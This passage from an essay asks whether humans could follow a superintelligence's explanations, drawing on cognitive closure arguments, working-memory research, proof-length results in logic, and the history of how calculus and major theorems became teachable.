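Patel also pressed Deutsch on which people his claim covers. Patel said that 21 to 24 percent of Americans in a national literacy survey were at the lowest level, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

Deutsch said that people who cannot read a driving licence could understand quantum computing, apart from those with serious brain defects, because so large a share of the population could not all have faulty hardware. He thinks they in effect belong to another culture and would have to learn a good deal of ours first. He compared them with Brett Hall, who interviewed him together with Naval. Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to go through learning it. Deutsch's own relatives quickly learned languages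 they had never wanted to speak, because they had to migrate.

Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which would be strange if ability depended on culture and choice. Deutsch suggested that the twins share some unnoticed trait, perhaps in their appearance, that leads both sets of parents to treat them alike. That is possible, but he couldn't say what the trait might be. His account is also difficult to test, because any failure to learn may be explained as not wanting to learn enough.

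Still, the figures don't refute Deutsch. A survey of what adults can do now doesn't measure what they could learn in twenty years with good teachers, and even if people inherit large differences in how fast they learn, the slower ones may still be able to learn anything the faster ones can. Patel also asked whether the "village idiot" could create the theory of quantum computing, which is much harder than following somebody else's account of it. His evidence is a serious problem for the claim if it covers every adult, but much less of one if it covers only specialists.

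### Minds that cannot form the concept

The philosopher Colin McGinn published the best-known argument that some things are beyond human understanding in 1989. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of it. Monkeys may grasp things that are closed to rats, and humans may grasp things that are closed to monkeys. McGinn saw no reason why another type of mind could not grasp things that are closed to humans.

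McGinn's main example was how brains produce consciousness. He believed that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people cannot form a concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not the brain, and studying the brain shows us only things arranged in space. He thought neither could lead us to the property that connects them. He later added that human minds understand a thing by breaking it into elements that combine according to laws, and that consciousness cannot be broken down this way. Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery* quotes his verdict from 2000 that the bond between mind and brain is a mystery "that human intelligence will never unravel".

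The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people have not solved but could, from mysteries, which they could never solve. As Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) describe his reasoning in *The end of science?*, people do science with a "science forming faculty" that is part of their biology, and Chomsky regards it as a truism that a biological faculty has limits.

Jerry Fodor thought that any finite mind, evolved or not, has some built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be thoughts that "we are unequipped to think". Philosophers call this epistemic boundedness. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, Fodor allowed that we might not be smart enough to solve the problem of consciousness, or might be "smart in the wrong way".

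Fodor's argument is hard to dispute as far as it goes, but it also applies to a superintelligence, which would be a finite mind with a structure too. In computing, a universal machine has a fixed structure, which may be a very short table of rules, and can still run every program. It has limits, such as Turing's proof that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop, but all other computers have the same limits. Human minds might likewise have limits and still be able to understand everything a superintelligence could. To support the comparison with dogs, Fodor would have to show that a superintelligence's structure permits thoughts that ours excludes.

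Another argument for closure is that our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe, so natural selection wouldn't have favored the ability to do so. Boudry and colleagues reply by imagining alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens see that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and predict that they will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. Humans have hardly changed biologically since then, yet they now understand a good deal about both. The story shows that we can't infer a mind's limits from the conditions in which it evolved. But Boudry and colleagues had to use subjects that humans have come to understand, because they couldn't have told the story about ones that humans never will.

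### Whether understanding a question brings the answer within reach

Daniel Dennett, reviewing McGinn's work in 1991, was unimpressed by the monkey example. Monkeys don't understand what physicists say about electrons, but they don't understand the questions either, so nothing about electrons puzzles them. People understand questions about consciousness well enough to be puzzled. Dennett wanted a clear case of a creature that was baffled by a question and would stay baffled even if told the true answer.

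Dogs stuck in a bush may come close to this. Deutsch told Patel that they can only shake themselves, because they have no concept of making matters worse for a moment to get free. A stuck dog has a problem and wants it solved, yet nobody could explain the solution to it. One can object that wanting to get out is not the same as understanding a question, and that perhaps nothing without language understands one.

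In human cases, the failure to understand is clearer but less permanent. A four-year-old can ask why the sky is blue but be unable to follow a correct answer about how air scatters light. The ancient Greeks needed only the ideas of the sun and heat to ask what makes the sun hot. The answer is that hydrogen nuclei in its core fuse into helium and release energy, and no ancient Greek had the concept of a nucleus. So someone can understand a question without having the concepts to understand its answer. In both cases, though, people could acquire the missing concepts, the child by growing up and physicists after more than two thousand years.

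In a later remark that Boudry and colleagues quote, Dennett added that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has thereby raised "a topic of investigation". This is the more useful half of his reply, because someone who understands a question can reject bad answers, notice when a partial answer makes things clearer, and tell a teacher where the explanation stopped making sense. This doesn't ensure that they will understand the full answer, but it gives them a way to start, which a dog doesn't have.

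Dennett's reply also leaves out questions that we cannot frame. If a whole field of questions were closed to people, they would presumably not notice, just as dogs do not notice that they lack calculus. People's record of answering the questions they do ask would be no evidence about whether such a field exists. A superintelligence could provide evidence by telling people that the field exists and trying to teach it. If the best specialists worked at it for decades and still could not say what the questions were, that would be much better evidence of cognitive closure than anything McGinn had.

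### True theories that nobody finds intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two ways people might fail to understand something. People are representationally closed to part of the world if they can never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. McGinn argues that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but much of his case describes how bewildering the subject is ("the head spins"). People might have a true theory and still find the subject bewildering. The criticism is fair to those passages, but less fair to his argument that neither introspection nor studying the brain could supply the necessary concept.

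Boudry and colleagues use the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, to show how people can reason correctly about what they cannot picture. Each corner of a tesseract corresponds to a string of four digits, each 0 or 1, such as 0110, so there are 16 corners. An edge joins two corners whose strings differ in exactly one digit, so four edges meet at every corner. Multiplying 16 by four gives 64, but this counts each edge twice, so a tesseract has 32 edges. Anyone who follows this reasoning understands why there are 32 edges without being able to picture a tesseract.

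Vlerick and Boudry's main example is superposition in quantum mechanics, in which a particle seems to be in two places at once. Suppose a physicist sends single photons at a half-silvered mirror, which gives each photon two possible routes, and the routes meet at a second such mirror with a detector at each exit. To find the chance that a photon reaches a given detector, she assigns each route a number called an amplitude, adds the two amplitudes and squares the result. She can arrange the apparatus so that the amplitudes for one detector are ½ and −½. These add up to 0, so no photons arrive there. If she then blocks one route, only a single amplitude of ½ or −½ remains, and a quarter of the photons reach the detector that none reached when both routes were open.

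A teenager can do this sum, and physicists have confirmed predictions of this kind many times, but hardly anybody finds the result natural. Boudry and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's remark that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". He may have meant that nobody finds it intuitive, but physicists can still check one another's calculations and use the theory to design lasers. On the five levels of following, they can check the steps and use the ideas on new problems, but they disagree about whether they know why the theory is true. A superintelligence's explanation could therefore be useful to people even if it always seemed absurd to them.

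The feeling may also fade with expertise. According to Boudry and colleagues, a beginner in quantum mechanics can only trust the mathematics, while an expert often senses that a conclusion is wrong before finding the mistake. Physicists develop this sense partly through analogies, which can build on earlier ones. People once found it bizarre that the earth goes round the sun, but Newton made orbits easier to imagine by comparing them to the path of a cannonball fired from a mountain. Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system.

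### Extending the mind with tools

Boudry and colleagues are optimistic mostly because of what people can do with help. Nobody can see X-rays, but film makes them visible. No climate scientist can model the atmosphere unaided. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. People can combine such aids without any obvious limit. Anyone who declares a problem permanently beyond us must therefore show that no possible combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented, would bring us closer to solving it.

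No one could meet that demand, and it would be equally hard to show that some combination of tools will be enough for every problem. The examples also differ in how much of the reasoning is left to the person. X-ray film provides evidence that a person then interprets. A climate model does much of the reasoning itself, and a scientist may trust its forecast without being able to trace why the model produced it. If a superintelligence counts as a tool in this sense, "people with tools" can understand everything it understands, but only because it is one of the tools. The universality claim is relevant to explanation only if the people themselves come to understand.

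Boudry and colleagues compare the limits of understanding to a swamp, in which each step takes more effort than the last but no particular step is impossible. They allow that some theories may eventually be too hard for all but a few people, and then for everyone. On this view, whether a person can follow an explanation depends on how long it is and how much of it they must keep in mind at once. Specialists can master a theory that takes fifteen years to learn, but no individual could master one that takes two hundred unless somebody found a shorter way to explain it.

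## How much of an argument a person can hold and read

Psychologists have measured how much a person can keep in mind at once, and logicians have studied how long a proof may have to be. Both matter for whether patience and Egan's notebook would be enough for a person to follow superintelligent reasoning.

### How many things a person can relate at once

Working memory holds the few items that a person can keep in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that it holds about seven. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed later experiments and put the limit at three to five items, about four on average. People often seem to do better because they group items into what psychologists call chunks. Few people could remember the letters FBICBSIBMIRS one by one, but an American who notices the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS has only four things to remember.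 To measure the underlying limit, experimenters have to stop people from forming chunks, for example by showing them too much too quickly.

Cowan acknowledges that the figure is controversial and lists seven opposing views. One is that memories fade with time rather than run out of room, and another is that each task has its own limit. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit applies to the links between items. He gave people lists of words and tested them on one word from each list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but they nearly always confused the right word with another from the same list. They remembered which words they had seen but not where each one belonged. Someone reading a proof might similarly remember every symbol but forget what each one stands for.

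Following an argument depends on relating things, and Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many variables people can relate at once. They showed bar graphs of invented results to 30 academics used to such data, and asked them to complete sentences to match the graphs. For example, a graph about cakes might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. In a three-way interaction, that difference between the flavours would itself depend on something else, such as whether the cake has icing. Each additional variable makes the whole pattern depend on one more thing.

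The experimenters used unfamiliar problems so that the participants couldn't rely on chunks they already had. They also compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions. Each problem took eight bars to show, so the number of bars couldn't explain any difference in difficulty. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and with five variables the academics did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news article about the experiment, quotes participants who said they "kept losing information" or had lost track.

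Graeme Halford concluded that people can conceive of at most four dimensions, and his claim in *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that we would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world seems too strong. The reasoning that gives a tesseract 32 edges also works for a five-dimensional cube, which has 32 corners with five edges at each, and so 80 edges. A five-way interaction is no harder to calculate. Given the heights of its 32 bars, a person can subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number is left, which measures the interaction. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers.

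According to Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Relational knowledge*, people deal with a relation that is too complex by splitting it into smaller steps or recoding it into something simpler, and recoding hides some of the relations. The final number in the cake calculation gives the size of the interaction but doesn't show which cakes are responsible for it. A person may check all 31 subtractions and still not grasp why the result is so large.

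The same review treats matching one set of relations to another as the ability that best distinguishes human thinking from that of other animals. Chimpanzees may have part of this ability, since they manage only simple analogies, such as that a small square is to a large square as a small circle is to a large one. If this is right, we can make the comparison with dogs more specific by supposing that a superintelligence could relate twenty variables as easily as we relate three. It would grasp at once what we could only work out in pieces, and its explanations would help us only if those pieces formed groups that we could learn.

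### How experts group what they see

William Chase and Herbert Simon studied this kind of grouping in chess players in 1973. They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With about two dozen pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly on his first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner. His advantage came from recognising familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembering each group as one item, rather than from a better memory in general. Simon and Fernand Gobet later found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

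A definition can do the same for a mathematician. Nine numbers arranged in a square can describe any rotation of an object about a fixed point. Combining two rotations takes 27 multiplications and 18 additions. Someone who has the concept of a rotation can treat each set of nine numbers as one thing, so the fact that two rotations in a row always amount to a single rotation involves only three things. The definition works because the nine numbers depend on one another, so that an axis and an angle determine them all. Nine numbers picked at random almost never describe a rotation, just as randomly placed chess pieces rarely form a group that a master knows.

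The material's structure can matter more than the number of items. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 220 students comparisons such as "B is less than G" and "G is greater than K" and asked them to put the letters in order without making notes. The students averaged 9.66 correct answers out of ten with three letters and 9.52 with four. Four variables were much harder in the cake experiment, probably because the layers of an interaction don't fit into a single row as letters do.

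Some material has no structure that would allow a shorter description. There are 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes-or-no variables, and a rule could assign a yes or no answer to each. If the rule is "yes when at least eleven of the variables are yes", one sentence explains it. But there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to a million binary digits, or roughly 20,000 words of text. So fewer than one rule in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵ has a description that short. New concepts can't shorten the others to that length, because their definitions would be part of the description.

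This barely supports the comparison with dogs, since a rule with no pattern gives a superintelligence nothing to explain either. It could only look up the answers in a table, which people can do too. The difficult cases are rules with enough pattern for a machine to learn them but not enough for a short description. The networks that recognise top quarks in Schwartz's example may have learned such rules. People might master some of them by acquiring new chunks, but that can take a long time. Simon and Chase estimated that becoming a chess grandmaster takes at least about ten years of intense practice.

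### Short theorems with very long proofs

An argument made entirely of easy steps can still have too many for a person to read. A mathematician who read one page of proof an hour, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would read 80,000 pages in forty years. At 3,000 symbols a page, that is 240 million symbols. In standard formal systems of mathematics, some theorems short enough to state in a line have no proof shorter than this, and no computable formula based on a theorem's length can limit how long its shortest proof will be.

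No formula that a computer can calculate sets such a limit. To see why, take a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. Assume that the system is strong enough to describe computer programs and proves nothing false. Now suppose somebody had a formula guaranteeing that every theorem of n symbols has a proof of at most, say, 1,000 × n² symbols. A computer could then do the following with any statement:

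1. Count the symbols in the statement and use the formula to find the greatest length its shortest proof could have.
2. Write out every string of symbols up to that length. There are enormously many, but not infinitely many.
3. Check whether any of the strings is a proof of the statement. If none is, the statement has no proof at all, because the formula guarantees that a provable statement has a proof within the limit.

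The computer would take absurdly long, but it would always determine whether the statement was provable. It could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, by checking whether the statement "this program stops" is provable. If the program stops, a complete record of its run can serve as the proof. If it never stops, there is no proof, because the system proves nothing false. But Turing showed that no program can determine this for every program, so the formula cannot exist.

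The argument also works if the formula allows proofs of 2ⁿ symbols, or any other length that a computer can calculate. Whatever the limit, some theorems have only longer proofs. There must be infinitely many such theorems, because anyone could write a finite list of exceptions into the formula.

A superintelligence could not write out a proof of 10¹⁰⁰ symbols either. But a machine that wrote a billion symbols a second for a year would produce about 3 × 10¹⁶ of them, about 130 million times what the mathematician could read in a career. The proofs that would separate us from the machine are those short enough for it to write but too long for us to read.

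### How a stronger system shortens a proof

A proof's length also depends on which methods its author may use. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that any number with the property passes it on to the next number. One could prove that 1,073,741,824 has the property by going up one number at a time, but that takes more than a billion steps. Proving intermediate results, or lemmas, is much quicker. Using the rule twice shows that any number with the property passes it to the number two above it. Using that lemma twice shows the same for the number four above, and each further lemma doubles the distance. The 30th lemma covers a distance of 1,073,741,824, so the whole proof takes only about 60 steps.

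New axioms can shorten proofs even more. Consider the statement "This statement has no proof in system S of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to write such self-referring statements in the language of arithmetic. If S proves nothing false, the statement must be true, because if it were false, S would have a proof of it. S can prove the statement by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it. But since the statement is true, any proof in S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

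The argument that the statement is true took only one sentence because it relied on the assumption that S proves nothing false. Gödel had also shown that S cannot prove even the weaker claim that it never contradicts itself. That claim is enough for the argument, so adding it to S as an axiom produces a stronger system in which the statement has a short proof.

In 1936 Gödel announced a more general result, now called the speed-up theorem. He compared a series of arithmetic systems, in which the first covers only numbers, the second adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. Each system has infinitely many theorems that can be proved in some number of lines, n, in the next system but need more than 2ⁿ lines in the original. The same is true if 2ⁿ is replaced by any other function that a computer can calculate. Gödel gave no detailed proof, and Samuel Buss published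 the first known one in 1994.

The philosopher George Boolos found a more concrete example in 1987. One of its premises is a rule, like the one above, that if a number has a certain property, so does the next. Its conclusion is that one particular number has the property. That number is so large that a proof in ordinary logic, which allows statements only about individual numbers, would need more symbols than any physical machine could write. In a logic that also allows statements about sets of numbers, the proof takes about a page.

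So people who face an unreadable proof might ask a superintelligence for a stronger system of axioms. A new axiom might shorten the proof from a million pages to two, but people would then need a reason to believe the axiom. Each stronger system whose proofs a program can check also has theorems with no proof short enough to read, because the argument about formulas applies to it as well.

The truths people care about may still have readable proofs. Logicians built these examples to have long proofs in a particular system, and a famous conjecture may have a forty-page proof that nobody has found. Textbook theorems are poor evidence either way. Mathematicians could prove them only because the proofs were short enough to find, so these theorems may not be typical of the ones a superintelligence would prove.

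### Understanding divided among many readers

Writing an argument down helps with both limits. It stores intermediate results, so a reader can concentrate on one step at a time and continue the next day. This does not shorten the reading, but a group can do so by dividing the work.

Suppose a proof runs to 100,000 pages, more than one person could read in a career. Its author could divide it into 1,000 parts of 100 pages, each proving one lemma. A thousand mathematicians could read one part each in two and a half weeks, and an editor could read only the statements of the lemmas and the argument that derives the theorem from them. The editor would also have to check that the parts fit together, because if one part proves a lemma for finite sets and another applies it to an infinite set, both readers might find nothing wrong with their own pages.

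If all goes well, the group has checked every step of the proof. Each member has checked only a thousandth of it herself, so she has good reason to believe the theorem mostly because she trusts the others. She may also understand why her own lemma is true and be able to use its ideas on new problems. Boudry and colleagues credit the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson with understanding it as a community. Those physicists are probably in much the same position as the members of this group.

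Whether anybody grasps why the whole theorem is true depends largely on the editor. If the 1,000 lemmas follow from a dozen main ideas, she may be able to explain the proof to the others. If they don't, it seems wrong to say that the group grasps what no member does. The group can still answer some of the questions that a person who grasped the whole proof could answer. For example, each member can check whether her own part uses a particular assumption, which helps the group find out whether the proof works without it. But if parts 12 and 840 use the same trick in different notation, someone has to hold both parts in mind to notice, and connections like this often show why a proof works.

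Software could help find such connections by comparing every part with every other, and a proof checker could do all the checking. A superintelligence might also rewrite the proof with better lemmas and definitions until it was as short as possible, but people would find it hard to tell whether it had succeeded. It could show that a ten-page formal proof exists by producing one, but if none exists, it might have no short way to prove that. A thousand mathematicians might therefore read a 100,000-page proof without learning that a ten-page one exists.

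## How hard mathematics became teachable

Mathematicians have often found a short argument for a result many years after a long one. In the best cases, most famously calculus, they have turned an argument that few people alive could follow into one that students learn in a week.

### Calculus from 1684 to the classroom

Gottfried Leibniz published his differential calculus in 1684 in a six-page Latin article. It gave rules for finding the tangent to a curve and the curve's highest and lowest points, with almost no explanation of why the rules worked. Jakob Bernoulli, one of the best mathematicians in Europe, wrote to Leibniz in 1687 to ask for help. Leibniz was travelling and did not reply until 1690, by which time Jakob and his younger brother Johann had worked out the method themselves. Johann later called the article a riddle rather than an explanation.

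Johann Bernoulli gave paid lessons to a French nobleman, the Marquis de l'Hôpital, who turned them into the first textbook of differential calculus in 1696. A determined reader could now learn the method from a book, twelve years after Leibniz's article. Leonhard Euler's textbooks, which appeared from 1748 onwards, reorganised the subject around functions, such as sin x, instead of curves.

The early calculus textbooks taught students to find how steeply the curve y = x² rises by increasing x by an infinitely small amount, dx. This increases x² by 2x dx + dx², and dividing by dx gives a slope of 2x + dx. Students then dropped the remaining dx because it was infinitely small, which left 2x. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected to the weak point in this method, which was that dx could not be nonzero during the division and zero immediately afterwards.

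Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who taught engineering students in Paris, based his 1821 textbook on limits. Some decades later, Karl Weierstrass lectured in Berlin on the modern definition of a limit, which uses no infinitely small quantities. For the curve y = x², the slope over an ordinary small step h is 2x + h. Its limit is 2x because the error, h, stays below any chosen tolerance if the step is small enough.

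Good definitions help ordinary people avoid mistakes that great mathematicians made, although Weierstrass's definition is no easier for beginners and most school courses still introduce limits informally. Cauchy claimed in his textbook that when infinitely many continuous functions add up to a function, the total is also continuous. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception five years later. Undergraduates now learn definitions that separate two ways such a sum can approach its total, and they learn that Cauchy's theorem holds for only one of them.

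Calculus became a school subject in the twentieth century. The College Board, an American organisation, sets two Advanced Placement calculus exams for secondary-school pupils. In May 2025, 286,722 students took the easier exam, and 64.2 percent scored at least 3 out of 5, which usually counts as a pass (College Board, *AP Calculus AB Student Score Distributions*, 2025). Another 160,954 took the harder exam, and 78.6 percent passed (College Board, *AP Calculus BC Student Score Distributions*, 2025). In 2026, the pass rates were 65 and 82 percent respectively (College Board, *2026 AP Score Distributions*, 2026).

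About 310,000 pupils passed in 2025 and about 137,000 did not, although most of them had chosen an advanced course. A pass may also require less understanding than it appears to. The geometer William Thurston complained in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that professors set tests much easier than the material they have "covered" and then grade them on a scale that requires little understanding. The figures are good evidence that very many teenagers can use calculus, but weaker evidence that they grasp why it works.

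### One area, found in two ways

A single problem shows how much work calculus saves. Take the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1, and ask for the area between the curve and the horizontal axis. Archimedes solved an equivalent problem in the third century BC. In modern coordinates, his method goes as follows:

1. Draw a straight line from the point (0, 0) to the point (1, 1). The area under this line is ½. The curve sags below the line, so the area we want is ½ minus the sliver between them.
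2. Fit a triangle into the sliver, with two corners at the ends of the line and the third on the curve at x = ½. Its area is 1/8.
3. This leaves two thinner slivers. Fit a triangle into each in the same way. Each has an area of 1/64, so together they add 1/32, a quarter of the first triangle.
4. Continue in this way. Each round adds a quarter of what the previous round added, so the total always stays below 1/6 but comes as close to it as we like.
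5. The sliver's area must then be exactly 1/6. If it were larger, the triangles would eventually cover more than 1/6, because they leave as little of the sliver uncovered as we like. If it were smaller, the triangles would eventually cover more than the sliver that contains them.

The area under the curve is therefore ½ − 1/6 = 1/3.

A pupil today uses the rule that the area under xⁿ from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1), and finds in one line that the area under x² is 1/3. The reason behind the rule is also short. If the right-hand edge of the region under x² moves from x to x + dx, the region gains a strip of height x² and width dx, so its area grows at the rate x². The pupil needs a quantity that grows at this rate, such as x³/3, which equals 1/3 at x = 1.

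The rule also covers problems that Archimedes' argument does not. His fourth step works because, on this parabola, triangles of equal width have equal areas wherever they are. That isn't true for y = x³, so he would have needed a new argument. The pupil just replaces 2 with 3 and gets 1/4. Most of the reasoning is now in a general theorem connecting areas with rates of growth, which a course proves once. The disadvantage is that a pupil can apply the rule without having followed that proof, whereas anyone who finishes Archimedes' argument has checked why the answer is 1/3.

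### Notation and abstraction

A better notation can save work even when the ideas stay the same. In Roman numerals, 47 × 36 is XLVII × XXXVI. These symbols don't help with multiplication, so the Romans calculated on counting boards. In place-value notation, a digit's position shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds. Anyone who knows the products up to 9 × 9 can use it to multiply numbers of any length, which is why schoolchildren could check Cole's factors.

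Leibniz's notation also made a rule about rates of change easy to remember. If y changes three times as fast as u, and u changes twice as fast as x, then y changes six times as fast as x. In his symbols, the rule is dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx, where du seems to cancel as it would in ordinary fractions.

Abstraction saves work by letting one proof cover many subjects. For example, there are 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Doing two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone by one of the 24. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. The numbers 1 to 6 also form a group when you multiply them and keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, so a proof about all groups applies to both the rotations and the numbers.

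If you repeat any member of a finite group, you first return to the start after a number of steps that divides the size of the group. A cube has 24 rotations, and a quarter turn takes four steps to return to the start, and 4 divides 24. The same theorem applies to multiplying the six nonzero remainders on division by 7. Doubling repeatedly from 1 gives 2, 4 and then 8, which leaves remainder 1, so doubling takes three steps, and 3 divides 6. Pierre de Fermat knew the result about remainders in 1640, long before anybody had the idea of a group. A student who learns the general theorem gets his result as a special case, along with results about cubes and card shuffling.

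Thurston points out that even the name "group" helps, because it replaces a long phrase about systems of substitutions. He allows that such names may not have given experts new insight, but thinks they make insights much easier to communicate. Readers can hold such a name in mind as a single chunk.

### The prime number theorem from 1896 to 1980

The prime number theorem describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. The number of primes up to x is close to x divided by its natural logarithm, and the ratio between the two approaches 1 as x grows. For a million, the formula gives about 72,382, while the true count is 78,498. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the theorem in 1896. Zagier (1997) calls their proofs "long and intricate" in *Newman's Short Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*.

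Both proofs used the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, where s is a complex number. Euler had shown that this function equals a product with one factor for each prime, so its behaviour carries information about the primes. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin had to show that the function is never zero on the vertical line where the real part of s is 1, and then derive the theorem from this fact.

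De la Vallée Poussin's first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros on the line with real part 1 took about 25 pages. The version in Zagier's article, which goes back essentially to Hadamard, takes a few lines. Let μ be the order of the zero at some height on the line (the number of times the function vanishes there), and let ν be the order at twice that height. Both are whole numbers, and an order of 0 means there is no zero. Because a certain fourth power cannot be negative, 6 − 8μ − 2ν must be at least 0. If μ were 1 or more, the expression would be −2 or less. So μ is 0, and there is no zero at that height.

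Deriving the theorem from this fact remained difficult for much longer. Mathematicians "whittled down" the argument over decades (nLab, *proof of the prime number theorem*) until Donald Newman found a simple version in 1980. His version needs hardly anything beyond Cauchy's theorem, which students learn in a first course on complex analysis. Zagier's complete account fits in four pages, and *The Prime Number Theorem* (2020) spells out every detail for lecturers who want to teach it.

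Those four pages assume that the reader has already taken a course in complex analysis. A proof that avoids complex analysis is not necessarily easier. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1949, but Zagier describes it as very intricate and much less clearly motivated. Specialists could read the 1896 proofs, so the prime number theorem was never beyond human understanding. The later work allowed many more people to understand it with much less effort.

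### How understanding passes between people

Readers still have to understand a proof after it has been shortened, and Thurston's essay is largely about why this is difficult. He lists seven ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object and what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. He remembers learning each of these separately and then working to reconcile them. He says the differences between them begin to disappear once mathematicians translate them into formal definitions, unless somebody takes great care to preserve them. Someone who reads only the definitions may therefore learn less than the writer knew.

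According to Thurston, a mathematician can often explain a new proof to another specialist in the same subfield in minutes, because they can draw, gesture and ask questions. A lecture on the same proof takes an hour, and the written paper takes hours or days to read. All of these can take far longer for people outside the subfield. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of a proof about three-dimensional spaces to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand. Other parts took the analysts two minutes and the topologists an hour. Nobody in the audience had the background to follow some parts within an hour.

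William Thurston developed his ideas about three-dimensional manifolds alone over several years, and they went against thirty years of work in the field. He sent notes to about 1,200 people and concentrated on explaining his concepts rather than publishing every theorem he could prove. Readers told him that the notes were inspiring, but that their seminars had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. By 1994, quite a few mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject.

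Thurston had handled an earlier subject, foliations, differently. He proved dramatic theorems quickly and published them in a conventional style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were telling each other to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out". He thought that many interesting questions remained, but that his papers were too hard to learn from and left others little credit to earn. Two decades later, few mathematicians understood the subject as it had stood when he worked on it.

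These two cases are close to what people would face with a superintelligence, since both involve someone far ahead of the field trying to explain his work. The two audiences were about equally able, but what they learned depended heavily on how he explained it. If a superintelligence published only correct proofs, mathematicians might abandon the whole subject, as many abandoned foliations after Thurston's work there.

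However, his evidence is mostly his own recollection. Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, warned that someone of his extraordinary power should be careful about inferring what others need from his own experience. The seminars that spent three weeks on one section support their point, because those readers wanted the details as well as the ideas.

### A proof that has resisted simplification

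Mathematicians call a finite group simple if it cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime cannot be factored into smaller numbers. The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form a simple group, but the 24 rotations of a cube do not. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists them all. They fall into several infinite families, plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group has about 8 × 10⁵³ members.

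The proof supposes that the list is incomplete and takes the smallest simple group missing from it. All the smaller groups inside this one must be built from groups on the list, which limits what the missing group can look like. The proof then goes through an enormous number of cases and shows in each that the group was on the list after all.

More than 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in some 500 articles totalling between 10,000 and 15,000 pages. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein proposed a plan for dividing up the remaining work, and by about 1980 the specialists agreed that they had finished. But one large case still had a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004. Volker Remmert and Rebecca Waldecker write in EMS Magazine (2026) that people can check the articles one at a time, but that the proof is difficult or impossible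 to understand as a whole. They think such a project needs at least one person with the whole picture in mind, and that Gorenstein was such a person until he died in 1992.

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had by then begun a second-generation proof that would be shorter and collected in one place. One reason is that the people who know the original are growing old (Solomon is now in his late seventies), and their successors would find it very hard to reconstruct the proof from the articles. The first volume, *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (1994), appeared after Gorenstein's death. The tenth, Capdeboscq, Lyons and Solomon's *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10* (2023), has 570 pages and completes the treatment of one class of groups, but not the whole proof.

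The risk of losing the proof fell sharply in October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that the company's AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, had written the whole classification in Lean in 24 days. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the Lean version follows the original proof, but that the team found a problem in a published argument for one important theorem and had to take another route. Specialists who divide a long proof among themselves can evidently still miss errors.

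This gives people a better reason to believe the theorem but doesn't make it easier to learn. The Lean version has about 43.1 million lines. At fifty lines a page and one page per working hour, reading it would take about 430 years, compared with seven and a half years for 15,000 pages of the original. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) warns that formal languages often obscure the ideas behind a proof, but also expresses hope that maps of how results depend on one another will help readers find their way.

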